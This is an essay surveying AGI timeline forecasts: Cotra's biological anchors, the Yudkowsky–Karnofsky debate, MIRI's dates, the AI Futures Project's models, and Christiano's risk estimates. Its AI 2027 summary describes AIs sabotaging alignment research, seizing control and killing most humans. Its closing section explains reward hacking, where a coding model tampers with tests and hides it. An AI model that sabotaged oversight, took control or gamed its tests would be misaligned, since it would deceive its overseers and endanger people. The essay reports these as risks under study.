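Cotra made the best-known attempt to predict the date in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. She was forecasting "transformative AI", which she defined in a 2021 AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster. The world economy would then double every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

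The method, known as biological anchors, compares two quantities. The first is the amount of computation needed to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew this amount, so Cotra estimated it using several reference points from biology. The most natural was a neural network about as large as a human brain. Training such a network takes far more computation if it must act for a year before learning whether it did well than if it gets feedback every second. The largest anchor was all the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, around 10^45 operations. Training GPT-3, the leading language model in 2020, took about 10^23. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into a single probability distribution.

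The second quantity is how much computation a developer could afford in each future year, which grows as chips get cheaper and companies spend more. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed, and Cotra assumed they would halve it every two to three years.

The last step is to find, for each year, the probability that the affordable amount of compute exceeds the required amount. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarises the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Strictly, the calculation estimates when training becomes affordable. Cotra thought it would overstate the chances of transformative AI in the next few years, when data or testing might hold developers back, and understate them after several decades, when someone would probably have found another way to build it.

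### Yudkowsky's attack and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, called forecasting AGI from biological comparisons a trick that never works. The essay is an imaginary dialogue that starts in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec estimated that the brain performs ten trillion operations a second and predicted that supercomputers would match it by about 2010, so he expected strong AI around then. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive.

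Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much computing power exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power an AGI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first. They can't work out the rest from how much computation the brain uses, because an AI will use computation differently. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with that much power.

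Karnofsky (2021), then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, responded on its behalf in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He mainly argued that the method is meant to bound the date, not pinpoint it, as he also does in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He reasoned that once developers can afford a crude, brute-force route to transformative AI, they will probably take either that route or a cheaper one. The calculation therefore suggests roughly how late AGI could arrive, even if the first AGI works nothing like a brain.

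This defence works only if the brute-force route would succeed. Yudkowsky suspected that it would not, and that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level one might expect of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something close to the GPT design was a strong contender, and his view has held up better. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2023 that GPT-4 was in some ways already past where he had expected the approach to stop, and today's models are far more capable than GPT-4. He can fairly say that developers changed the method by adding a great deal of reinforcement learning, but Karnofsky's claim allowed for changes of that size.

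Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also argued about whether the median date in Cotra's 2020 report, about 2050, was suspicious in itself. Yudkowsky cited a half-serious rule, which he credits to Charles Platt, that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts fit the rule only loosely. His own median was about 2060, and several people he knew had medians of fifteen years or less after reading the same report.

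A forecast can keep putting an event the same distance away and still be reasonable. A commenter on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* gave the example of rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one. The right estimate is always twenty more rolls, even just before the one comes up. Platt's rule would discredit the forecasts only if forecasters had been getting information that should have changed the date.

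Yudkowsky has his imaginary opponents raise one objection that he can't fully answer. He had said both that biological estimates carry no information about the date and that Cotra's date was predictably too late, so they ask how anyone can know which way a meaningless number is wrong. He concedes the point and says that the method provides almost no information, but that 2050 looks too late based on his own separate picture of AI progress.

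### What went wrong with the estimate

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her own forecast earlier, giving a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median was now 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). She had lowered her threshold for what counts as transformative, thought it more likely that developers could train such a system on short tasks with quick feedback, and had seen faster progress than she expected. Her 2026 dates for parity are even earlier, though they concern different milestones.

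Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces the error in Cotra's original calculation mainly to algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year when it turned out to be about 200%. She was roughly right about spending and the price of chips. Her main evidence on algorithms was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold in seven years, or by half every 16 months. She assumed progress would be slower than that, because a broad ability seemed harder to optimise than a narrow benchmark. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones such as matching the 2012 system. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

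Cotra expected effective computation, meaning raw computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. In her model, it had to grow by a factor of about a trillion. Starting from 2020, that takes about 22 years at the slower rate, until roughly 2042, and less than 12 at the faster rate, until roughly 2032. (Cotra's own median was later than 2042 partly because she did not expect spending to keep growing so fast.) When the analyst John Crox put the measured rates into a successor to Cotra's model, it gave 2030.

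Astral Codex Ten concludes that the method was largely sound but that one bad number ruined it. Yudkowsky had expected a new paradigm to replace deep learning if AGI took long enough, and none has. But he had argued that AGI would come before 2050 either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because researchers found something better, and the first now looks likely.

Yudkowsky anticipated this kind of verdict. In the 2021 essay he predicted that people would one day look back and find that everything had happened on trend, though they could not have said beforehand which trend to follow. But Cotra's critics did identify the weak number in the model in advance. Yudkowsky himself had mocked the algorithmic-progress figure as a convenient dial for producing the answer "thirty years", and in 2022 a commenter on the *Two-year update* asked whether Cotra still assumed that efficiency doubled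 every 2.5 years, when others were finding that it doubled every year. The critics could not be sure how wrong the figure was, and a forecaster who had corrected it would still have needed the rest of the model, which Yudkowsky wanted to discard.

The revised date of 2030 hasn't been tested yet, so it can't be counted as a success. The gap between the forecasters is also smaller than their medians suggest. If transformative AI does arrive by 2031, someone who gave that a 40% chance in 2020 will have assigned it four times the probability that the report did, which was 10%. That would be a real advantage, but one event would not prove that either forecaster had the better method.

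### The dates MIRI has given anyway

Yudkowsky calls naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He worries that any number he stated would be worse than the intuition behind it, and that thinking about dates is bad for people's mental health. He and his colleagues have still said a lot about timing.

| When | Who | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Yudkowsky, aged 19 | 2020 is the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass humanity, with nanotechnological war before 2015 |
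| 2017 | Yudkowsky | An even-odds bet that AI will have wiped out humanity by the start of 2030 |
| 2021 | Yudkowsky | His behaviour implies a median for AGI "well before 2050" |
| December 2022 | Yudkowsky | A child conceived now may have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten, which would be in about 2028 |
| February 2024 | Yudkowsky, to *The Guardian* | The time remaining looks more like five years than fifty, but could be two or ten |
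| Late 2024 or after | MIRI | No surprise if superintelligence arrives in two or five years, and surprise if it takes more than twenty |
| 2025 | A MIRI researcher, in a personal capacity | AI 2027 is about right, with loss of control most likely in 2028 |

The last of these is a mode, and the same researcher put the median at around 2030 or 2031. MIRI's official statement is vaguer, but it can be turned into rough numbers. If "surprise" means a 10% chance that superintelligence takes more than twenty years, and the chance of its arrival is the same each year until it arrives, then the yearly chance is about 11%. That gives a median of six years and a 44% chance within five. If "surprise" means 20% instead, the median is between eight and nine years and the chance within five is 33%. Counting from the end of 2024, the statement therefore suggests roughly a one-in-three to nearly one-in-two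 chance of superintelligence before the 2030s. MIRI did not endorse these figures, and they would be lower if the yearly chance rose over time.

Yudkowsky has erred in both directions. The 1999 dates failed, as did his earlier hope that people might build AGI by 2005. He describes these errors in the 2021 essay and says he has since moved his estimates later because events seem to unfold more slowly than he guesses. He also underestimated how far GPT-style models would scale.

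The 2017 bet, which has three years to run, is with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan paid $100 at once because he could not collect if humanity were extinct, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity is still here on 1 January 2030. Astral Codex Ten treats this as 50–50 odds offered "not totally seriously". The terms are slightly better for Yudkowsky than even odds, because he has the use of the money for more than twelve years before the bet is settled. At a real interest rate of 2%, he would expect to break even if he thought extinction had about a 36% chance.

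Yudkowsky did better on mathematics. He was arguing about how smoothly AI would progress with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped invent training from human feedback, and both gave odds that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. AI did reach that standard, so Yudkowsky had given twice the probability to what happened. But he had also thought it much more likely not to happen, and a factor of two on one question is modest evidence that he understands AI progress better than Christiano does.

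Few of his other statements can be scored like this. Cotra's mistake is easy to find because she published her assumptions. A forecaster who mostly declines to give numbers will look better than one who writes them all down, even if he knows no more.

### Can anyone act without a date?

People act on probabilities about when AGI will arrive, even if they refuse to state them. Someone who campaigns to stop AI development now, instead of saving for a campaign in 2050, is acting as if AGI could well come before then. Yudkowsky accepts that his plans must imply some distribution over dates or else be incoherent, but he denies that writing the distribution down would improve it.

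The better argument for his position is that the decision to act hardly depends on the details of the timeline. For example, two invented forecasters, Ada and Ben, put the chance of AGI before 2030 at 10% and 35%. If both think AGI would have a one-in-four chance of ending in catastrophe, Ada's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from AGI before 2030 is 2.5% and Ben's is nearly 9%. Ben's estimate is three and a half times Ada's, but both have ample reason to want safeguards before 2030.

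Yudkowsky argues in the fire-alarm essay that longer timelines don't justify waiting either. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which astronomers see an alien fleet that will land in thirty years and people start preparing today. Yudkowsky says that anyone who prefers to wait should have a schedule of what to begin and when, and that he has never seen one for AI. He suspects that people who say "later" are mostly delaying out of habit. When MIRI was short of money, people who planned to donate "next year" often still had the same plan a year later.

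Some campaigners for a pause in AI development go further and say that constant discussion of timelines does harm. They think a good plan should still make sense after a new model release or a revised forecast. They have seen people drop projects that would have peaked in 2029 and spend months looking for something quicker that turned out to be worse. They argue that a project AGI might interrupt can still do plenty of good before AGI arrives.

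Forecasters reply that most of the world is not yet convinced that action is needed, and that careful estimates have helped persuade governments and the public to take AGI seriously. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, charges that Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement had bad timelines and badly underestimated the danger of superintelligence, and that these beliefs controlled funding. If he is right, wrong dates did damage, which supports the forecasters' case. A commenter in Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* suspects that social pressure led Open Philanthropy to estimate later dates, but admits that this is very hard to test.

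The date matters much more for choosing a plan than for deciding whether to have one. A government that wants the power to halt dangerous training runs should start building it whether AGI is four or twenty years away, because treaties and inspections take years to set up. Training a new generation of alignment researchers makes sense if AGI is twenty years away, but very little sense if it is four. Yudkowsky reasoned this way in 2023, when he said that the best hope was to stop AI development and make people more intelligent so that they could solve alignment, but doubted that there would be time for genetic engineering to work.

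## Forecasts built from trends in AI coding and research

Unlike Yudkowsky, who declines to do so, the AI Futures Project publishes a probability of AGI for every year, along with the assumptions behind it, and revises both every few months. Its members are also pessimists, and they think AI takeover is likely enough that they have drawn up a plan for delaying superintelligence. For most of 2026, its two best-known forecasters, Kokotajlo and Lifland, had median dates for AGI between about 2029 and 2035. In November, the whole group moved its forecasts much earlier. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the group's definition of AGI, will arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development by much.

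### The story of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story about the next few years. AI speeds up research at a leading American company through 2026. In early 2027 the company's AIs do nearly all of its coding, and China steals the model. The AIs then take over the research, each generation builds its successor faster, and about a year after automating coding they are superintelligent. Employees notice signs that the AIs are sabotaging alignment research. One employee leaks the evidence, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down.

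If the committee votes to carry on, the AIs build successors that share their goals, come to run the government and a vast robot economy, and in 2030 kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. If it votes to slow down, the company spends a few months switching to a safer design, which is enough to solve alignment. According to AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview with Lifland, the authors thought the first ending more likely. They also had trouble writing a happy ending that seemed realistic and didn't depend on solving alignment in a few months.

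When Lifland and Kokotajlo began the first draft of *AI 2027* in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. He thought AIs were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, so developers mainly had to train that one ability. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028, and his co-authors' medians ranged from later in the 2020s to the early 2030s. They kept the story set in 2027 because it was still about the most likely year and because moving the whole story would have been a lot of work. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested treating it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a 20% chance that events would move at least that fast.

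### From automated coding to superintelligence

The group's forecasts now start from the AI Futures Model, which it released in December 2025. The model splits AI research into two skills, coding and research taste. It simulates many possible futures, each with different values for the uncertain inputs.

In the first stage, AIs take over more and more of the coding until they reach the Automated Coder milestone. Faster coding lets a company set up experiments sooner, but the experiments still need chips to run on, so progress speeds up less than coding does.

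In the second stage, AIs acquire research taste. The stage ends when they reach the level of a Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. AIs with better taste learn more from each experiment, so taste helps even when chips are scarce. Lifland guesses that the best researchers get about four times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher.

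The pace of this stage depends on how quickly taste improves as models grow. On the model's scale, Lifland puts that rate at 2.3, Halstead at about 2.7 and Kokotajlo at 3. The AI Futures Project gives this difference as the main reason Kokotajlo expects a faster takeoff than Lifland. In August, Lifland raised his figure from 2.1 after seeing unpublished work by P-Zero Research, whose preliminary results suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had as much taste as human experts on tasks with checkable answers.

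In the third stage, AIs that do all the research keep improving themselves. Better AIs choose better experiments, which speeds up progress, but the easy discoveries run out, which slows it down. The pace depends on which effect is stronger. If the first doubling of research speed takes six months, ten doublings take about nineteen months if each takes 30% less time than the one before, or about thirteen years if each takes 20% longer.

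The forecast behind AI 2027 used a ratio of about 70%. In the December model with Lifland's inputs, if only taste improves, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last in the middle case, though doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. Growth in computing power shortens the slow cases, and half the simulations get from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within five years. Lifland and Kokotajlo's own medians for that gap were shorter, at two years and a year and a half respectively, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. In August they added the time needed to train each new AI model, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely.

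### Three ways of dating the Automated Coder

The first version of the model predicted when the Automated Coder would arrive by extending the trend in AI time horizons until AIs could handle tasks long enough to make human coders unnecessary. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The forecasters used an 80% success rate for their threshold. Nobody knows how long the tasks must be. In April, Kokotajlo cut his own requirement from three years of human work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the time horizon comes faster than the last, and this alone can shift the predicted date by many years.

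In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two other methods in August. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The forecasters guess how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder, then estimate when revenue will reach that level if the trend continues. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also rises when a company devotes more of its chips to customers, and no one knows the right threshold.

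The group's favourite is coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simple version of the method takes the amount above 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate:

wait = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at Automated Coder − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median guesses in August were an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. The part of the uplift above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028. The other rows below change one guess at a time.

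| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift at Automated Coder | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 8 months | 20 | 34 months | June 2029 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months | May 2029 |

All of these dates fall before 2030. The threshold matters little, because raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than one doubling. The doubling time matters most, because it multiplies everything else. With Kokotajlo's other guesses, the doubling time would have to be longer than about nine and a half months for the Automated Coder to arrive in the 2030s.

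The evidence for the doubling time is thin. The AI Futures Project relied on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported an uplift of 1.25 with the model they had in September 2025 and 4 with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The amount above 1 grew twelvefold in seven months, so it doubled about every two months. But Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. If it had arrived on trend, about a year after the earlier model, the doubling time would have been 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who sensed that uplift was growing more slowly. The two surveys also aren't quite comparable, because the first figure is a median among especially heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean.

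Other data suggest a slower rate. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI abilities, asked people how much AI had raised the value of their work. Respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The first two figures imply a doubling time of about seven months, which would move Kokotajlo's date to early 2029. The forecast for the following year implies about twenty months, far longer than the uplift method assumes, and would move the date to late 2033. However, the survey asked about value rather than coding speed, and people may be poor at forecasting their own productivity.

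### What each forecaster did with the results

Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. In August the group said its dates had become slightly earlier. At that point Kokotajlo gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

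Halstead published his first forecast in the same update. With his inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. One of his worries was that poor judgement or a failure to do what users want might limit AIs more than a lack of technical skill, and that these weaknesses might take longer to fix. He also gave a 25% chance that hidden delays would make the step from the Automated Coder to AGI take at least six months, even in model runs where it was faster.

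Lifland set his dates later than the model's for similar reasons. He had done the same with the AI 2027 forecast, where the model gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger coding milestone and he said 2030. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. He thinks a shortage of suitable training data might slow progress a bit. Kokotajlo moved the model's date only one month earlier and narrowed the range slightly.

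The group's dates now assume that nobody slows development. Before August the group had not settled whether they should, and some members made that assumption while the published documentation implied the opposite. The difference can decide whether someone expects a milestone before the 2030s, in the sense of giving it more than a 50% chance. Halstead's 60% for January 2030 meets that threshold. Someone who accepted that figure but also saw a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to push the milestone past that date would give it a 42% chance, which falls short.

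### How the dates have moved

The AI Futures Project has collected the two forecasters' past medians for AGI, some of which are reconstructions. In 2018, for instance, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, which the group reads as a median of about 2070. The figures for April 2026 are approximate because the group said only that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

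| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
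| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo made his big revision in 2020, and his median has stayed between 2027 and 2030 since. It fell to 2027 when he joined OpenAI in 2022. In February 2025 it rose to 2028, mainly because Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic persuaded him that there were gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. Later that year he thought events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

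Lifland, by contrast, discounted early dates in 2021 because he thought people who work on AI and its safety are disproportionately those who expect AGI soon. A year later, he found that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated AI's progress on two benchmarks, and he moved his forecast ten years earlier. After further surprises, his forecast was 2031 by April 2025. He then moved it later after correcting errors in the group's model and seeing evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down, and later again while the new model was in development.

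Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were about thirty years apart in 2021 and about four years apart by April 2026. The gap narrowed mostly because Lifland moved towards Kokotajlo, which counts in favour of Kokotajlo's early judgement. But this isn't independent confirmation, because Lifland says one of his revisions came partly from spending a lot of time around people who expected AGI soon, and the two have since built their models together.

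Around the start of 2026, newspapers reported the later dates inaccurately. Some articles compared the group's old most likely year with a new figure based on medians and implied that the group had been confident of 2027. Several attributed the new figure to Kokotajlo when the website was displaying Lifland's inputs. There was a real delay to report, as Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved later by about two and a half years since April 2025, and Lifland's by about three and a half. The year in the title probably added to the confusion, and the group concedes that it had not made its old medians or its new most likely year very prominent.

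### Behind schedule, then ahead of it

AI 2027 contains enough numbers to check against events. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported that real progress was moving at 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, their group had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures it counted and how it averaged them. The scenario starts in April 2025 and reaches the automation of coding 21 months later, at about the start of 2027. At 75% of that pace, this would take 28 months, until the middle of 2027. At 60%, it would take 35 months, until early 2028.

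Results for individual predictions varied widely around the average. The story's section on early 2026 is titled "Coding Automation", which suited the period well. In the next section, the Chinese government merges the country's AI companies and makes AI a national priority, but there is no sign of that. The authors also expected the leading company to be secure by now against criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees, and they doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI is. In the February grading, the speed-up of AI research by AI was at only about 17% of the predicted level. This was awkward for the forecast because everything in the story after 2026 depends on that speed-up.

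In November it appeared to be ahead of schedule instead. METR had spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the main numbers in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained about 29 points a year on an internal index of test scores, 1.9 times the earlier rate of about 15. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR then guessed that by October 2026 perhaps 80% of the extra speed was due to AI. That is about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would have raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its historical level.

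When the forecasters recreated AI 2027's trend in their model, the speed-up did not reach 1.7 until April 2027. If METR is right, reality was about five months ahead of the scenario. In August, Kokotajlo had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November, and his forecast was the most aggressive in the group.

In the November update, all six authors concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, but their methods don't agree as closely as that suggests.

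| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The three later dates leave out any further acceleration from automation, which the authors give as a reason to expect the milestone sooner. But the earliest date comes from an odd procedure, which keeps only the few simulations whose inputs happened to have extreme values, and those inputs then determine the rest of each simulation. When the authors added a second condition, that AI had sped up progress by only 1.2 times in May, the dates were later. They also investigated why their model had been so wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

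Another response to such a surprise is to doubt the measurement. Suppose METR's finding was ten times as likely if AI had raised the pace to 1.7 as it was if AI had not. Someone who started at 4% should then move to about 29%. The authors moved much further, and could fairly answer that the 4% came from a faulty model. That answer has some support. In the December model, they assumed that AI would speed up research much less before coding was fully automated than AI 2027 had assumed, which pushed their dates back by about two years. The November evidence suggests that they had overcorrected.

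### Is the speed-up real?

Outsiders can confirm the faster rise in test scores from published data, but they can't check most of METR's evidence about what caused it, because Anthropic removed material that it said could help other developers speed up their own research. The figures of 80% and 1.7 therefore rest largely on METR's judgement of documents that few other people have seen.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then changed position. One objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the main explanation, but not faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model of Greenblatt's, doubling the computing power for experiments relative to its trend raises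 the overall pace to 1.24 times its old level with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks the added computing power mattered about as much as AI assistance did.

The other objection is to staff's estimates of their own speed-up. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's researchers reported that AI made their work twelve times faster. The 1.7 figure requires a speed-up of roughly this size, because in Greenblatt's model even a sevenfold speed-up of researchers' work makes overall progress only about 1.6 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that a company with a true sevenfold speed-up would sooner fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI, and doubts that Anthropic's staff would agree to that. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies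 a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

That figure probably understates the total effect, because the question measures only what newer models add to GPT-5.2, which was itself a useful assistant. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be higher. But 1.3 and 12 are too far apart for either to be very reliable, and there are other reasons to doubt the higher one. METR's own staff, who know of research in which programmers overestimated how much AI had helped them, reported the smallest gains of any group in the May survey.

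The forecasters were already discounting the surveys. In August, Kokotajlo used an uplift of 2 when Anthropic's staff were reporting 4. He also pointed out that constant exaggeration has little effect on the trend. If staff always report three times the true gain, the doubling time stays the same and the Automated Coder arrives only about eight months later than the reports suggest. The trend is misleading if the exaggeration is growing, which is possible at a company where people talk about acceleration more every month.

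A reader of the August update raised a more basic objection, that AI could make human engineers much faster and still be unable to do the work without them. If people must do every task that AI can't, and AI does its own share almost instantly, a twentyfold speed-up means that AI has taken over 95% of the work. A company that fired its engineers at that point would have no one to do the other 5%. The full model assumes that AIs will eventually be able to do every coding task, so the last few per cent are automated soon after the rest. That is reasonable if the hard tasks are just longer versions of the easy ones, but if some of them need a different ability, uplift could grow for years without producing an Automated Coder.

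Even complete automation of AI research might not lead quickly to AGI. Tadepalli notes that many people who expect AGI later foresee a bottleneck here, because AIs will need data from fields where progress is slow and answers are hard to check. METR studied only AI research, so its report gives those people no reason to change their minds. The forecasters reply that a Superhuman AI Researcher would find ways to learn the other fields too, but they seem unsure how quickly AGI would follow. They think such a researcher will probably exist in 2027, but some of them may put the chance of AGI by the end of that year at little more than one in three.

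Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position between the two. He thinks the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is below 50%, though not far below, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that people are starting to treat 2027 as the baseline. When growth is self-reinforcing, small errors in measuring the acceleration produce large errors in the predicted date. He advises against any plan that fails if the crucial events come later.

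### How much of the forecast is judgement

The August update gave another reason for confidence, that methods based on time horizon, uplift and revenue all produced similar dates for the Automated Coder. This struck Kokotajlo because he had not worked out the results in his head before choosing the inputs. But the methods are less independent than they look, because the same three people chose the inputs for all of them and all three methods use the model's single projection of how fast computing power and algorithms will improve. If that projection is too fast, all the dates are too early. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his numbers for it.

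Thomas Kwa had made a related complaint in February in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), where he counted 33 adjustable inputs in the AI Futures Model. One of them, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, could by itself move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures group switched to uplift partly to address this problem, since the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder is easier to guess than the corresponding time horizon.

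Kwa built a model that has eight inputs and doesn't use time horizons. The share of AI research that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective computation grows. With one input set to the middle of Kwa's range, going from AI doing half of the research to 99% takes nearly a 500,000-fold increase in effective computation. Effective computation was growing about thirteenfold a year, and at that rate the increase would take just over five years. In Kwa's simulations, AI can do between a quarter and half of the research in January 2026, and the growth of computing power can slow after 2029. The median date for reaching 99% is 2032.

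That is later than the AI Futures Project's dates, and Kwa meant it to be cautious. The model assumes that AI never does all of the research, and it includes no added benefit from superhuman taste. Its inputs are educated guesses that Kwa put together in about fifteen hours. It came out before METR's investigation, and the speed-up reported there would presumably make its date earlier.

Even so, Kwa found it hard to get a very late date from the simulations. The date moved past 2036 only when Kwa combined two pessimistic assumptions, that automation responded slowly to better models and that new ideas became much harder to find. Kwa concluded that superhuman AI researchers will arrive before 2036 in any reasonable model of this kind, unless someone deliberately slows development or progress hits a wall. Kwa used "a wall" to mean that growth in computing power and research staff slows in about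 2030, no new design for AI systems turns up, and companies run out of useful things to spend their resources on.

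## Researchers who expected more time and now warn of the next few years

The measurements that moved the AI Futures Project in November 2026 also alarmed researchers who had long expected more time. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, these researchers think alignment is difficult but might be solved with enough effort. The best known is Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people could make it safe.

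### From 15% by 2030 to a coin flip

In *Paul Christiano*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano gave a 15% chance that AI would be capable of building a Dyson sphere, a vast array of solar collectors around the Sun, by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040. Building one would take far more than AGI, so his probability of AGI by 2030 was presumably above 15%. The same year, he put the overall probability of AI takeover at 22%, with no deadline, according to Longterm Wiki.

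Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he warned of a "meaningful risk" that fast-improving AI would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In a footnote, he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

Two months later he used stronger language, opening the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AIs pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he called the three-year risk "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped the true figure was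 lower, because governments might intervene. A week later, in Patel's 2026 interview, also titled *Paul Christiano*, he gave about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

His 2023 figures implied roughly a 3% chance of AI takeover by 2030, if his 22% estimate from that year is treated as the risk once very powerful AI exists. By September 2026 he put the chance of takeover by September 2029 at 15%, about five times as high. Shorter timelines alone would explain the increase only if he now thought AI capable of takeover was about 68% likely within three years. More likely, he has also raised his estimate of the danger, since he now argues that very fast progress would make alignment harder.

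### Why Christiano is worried

Part of his argument is that developers train AI agents with reinforcement learning, which rewards a score that is only a proxy for what people want. For example, developers might grade a coding model by whether its program passes a set of tests. The model can pass by writing a working program or by tampering with the tests, and training strengthens whichever it did. If developers penalize tampering, they discourage only the kinds they can detect. A more capable model can find more ways to cheat and hide them better.

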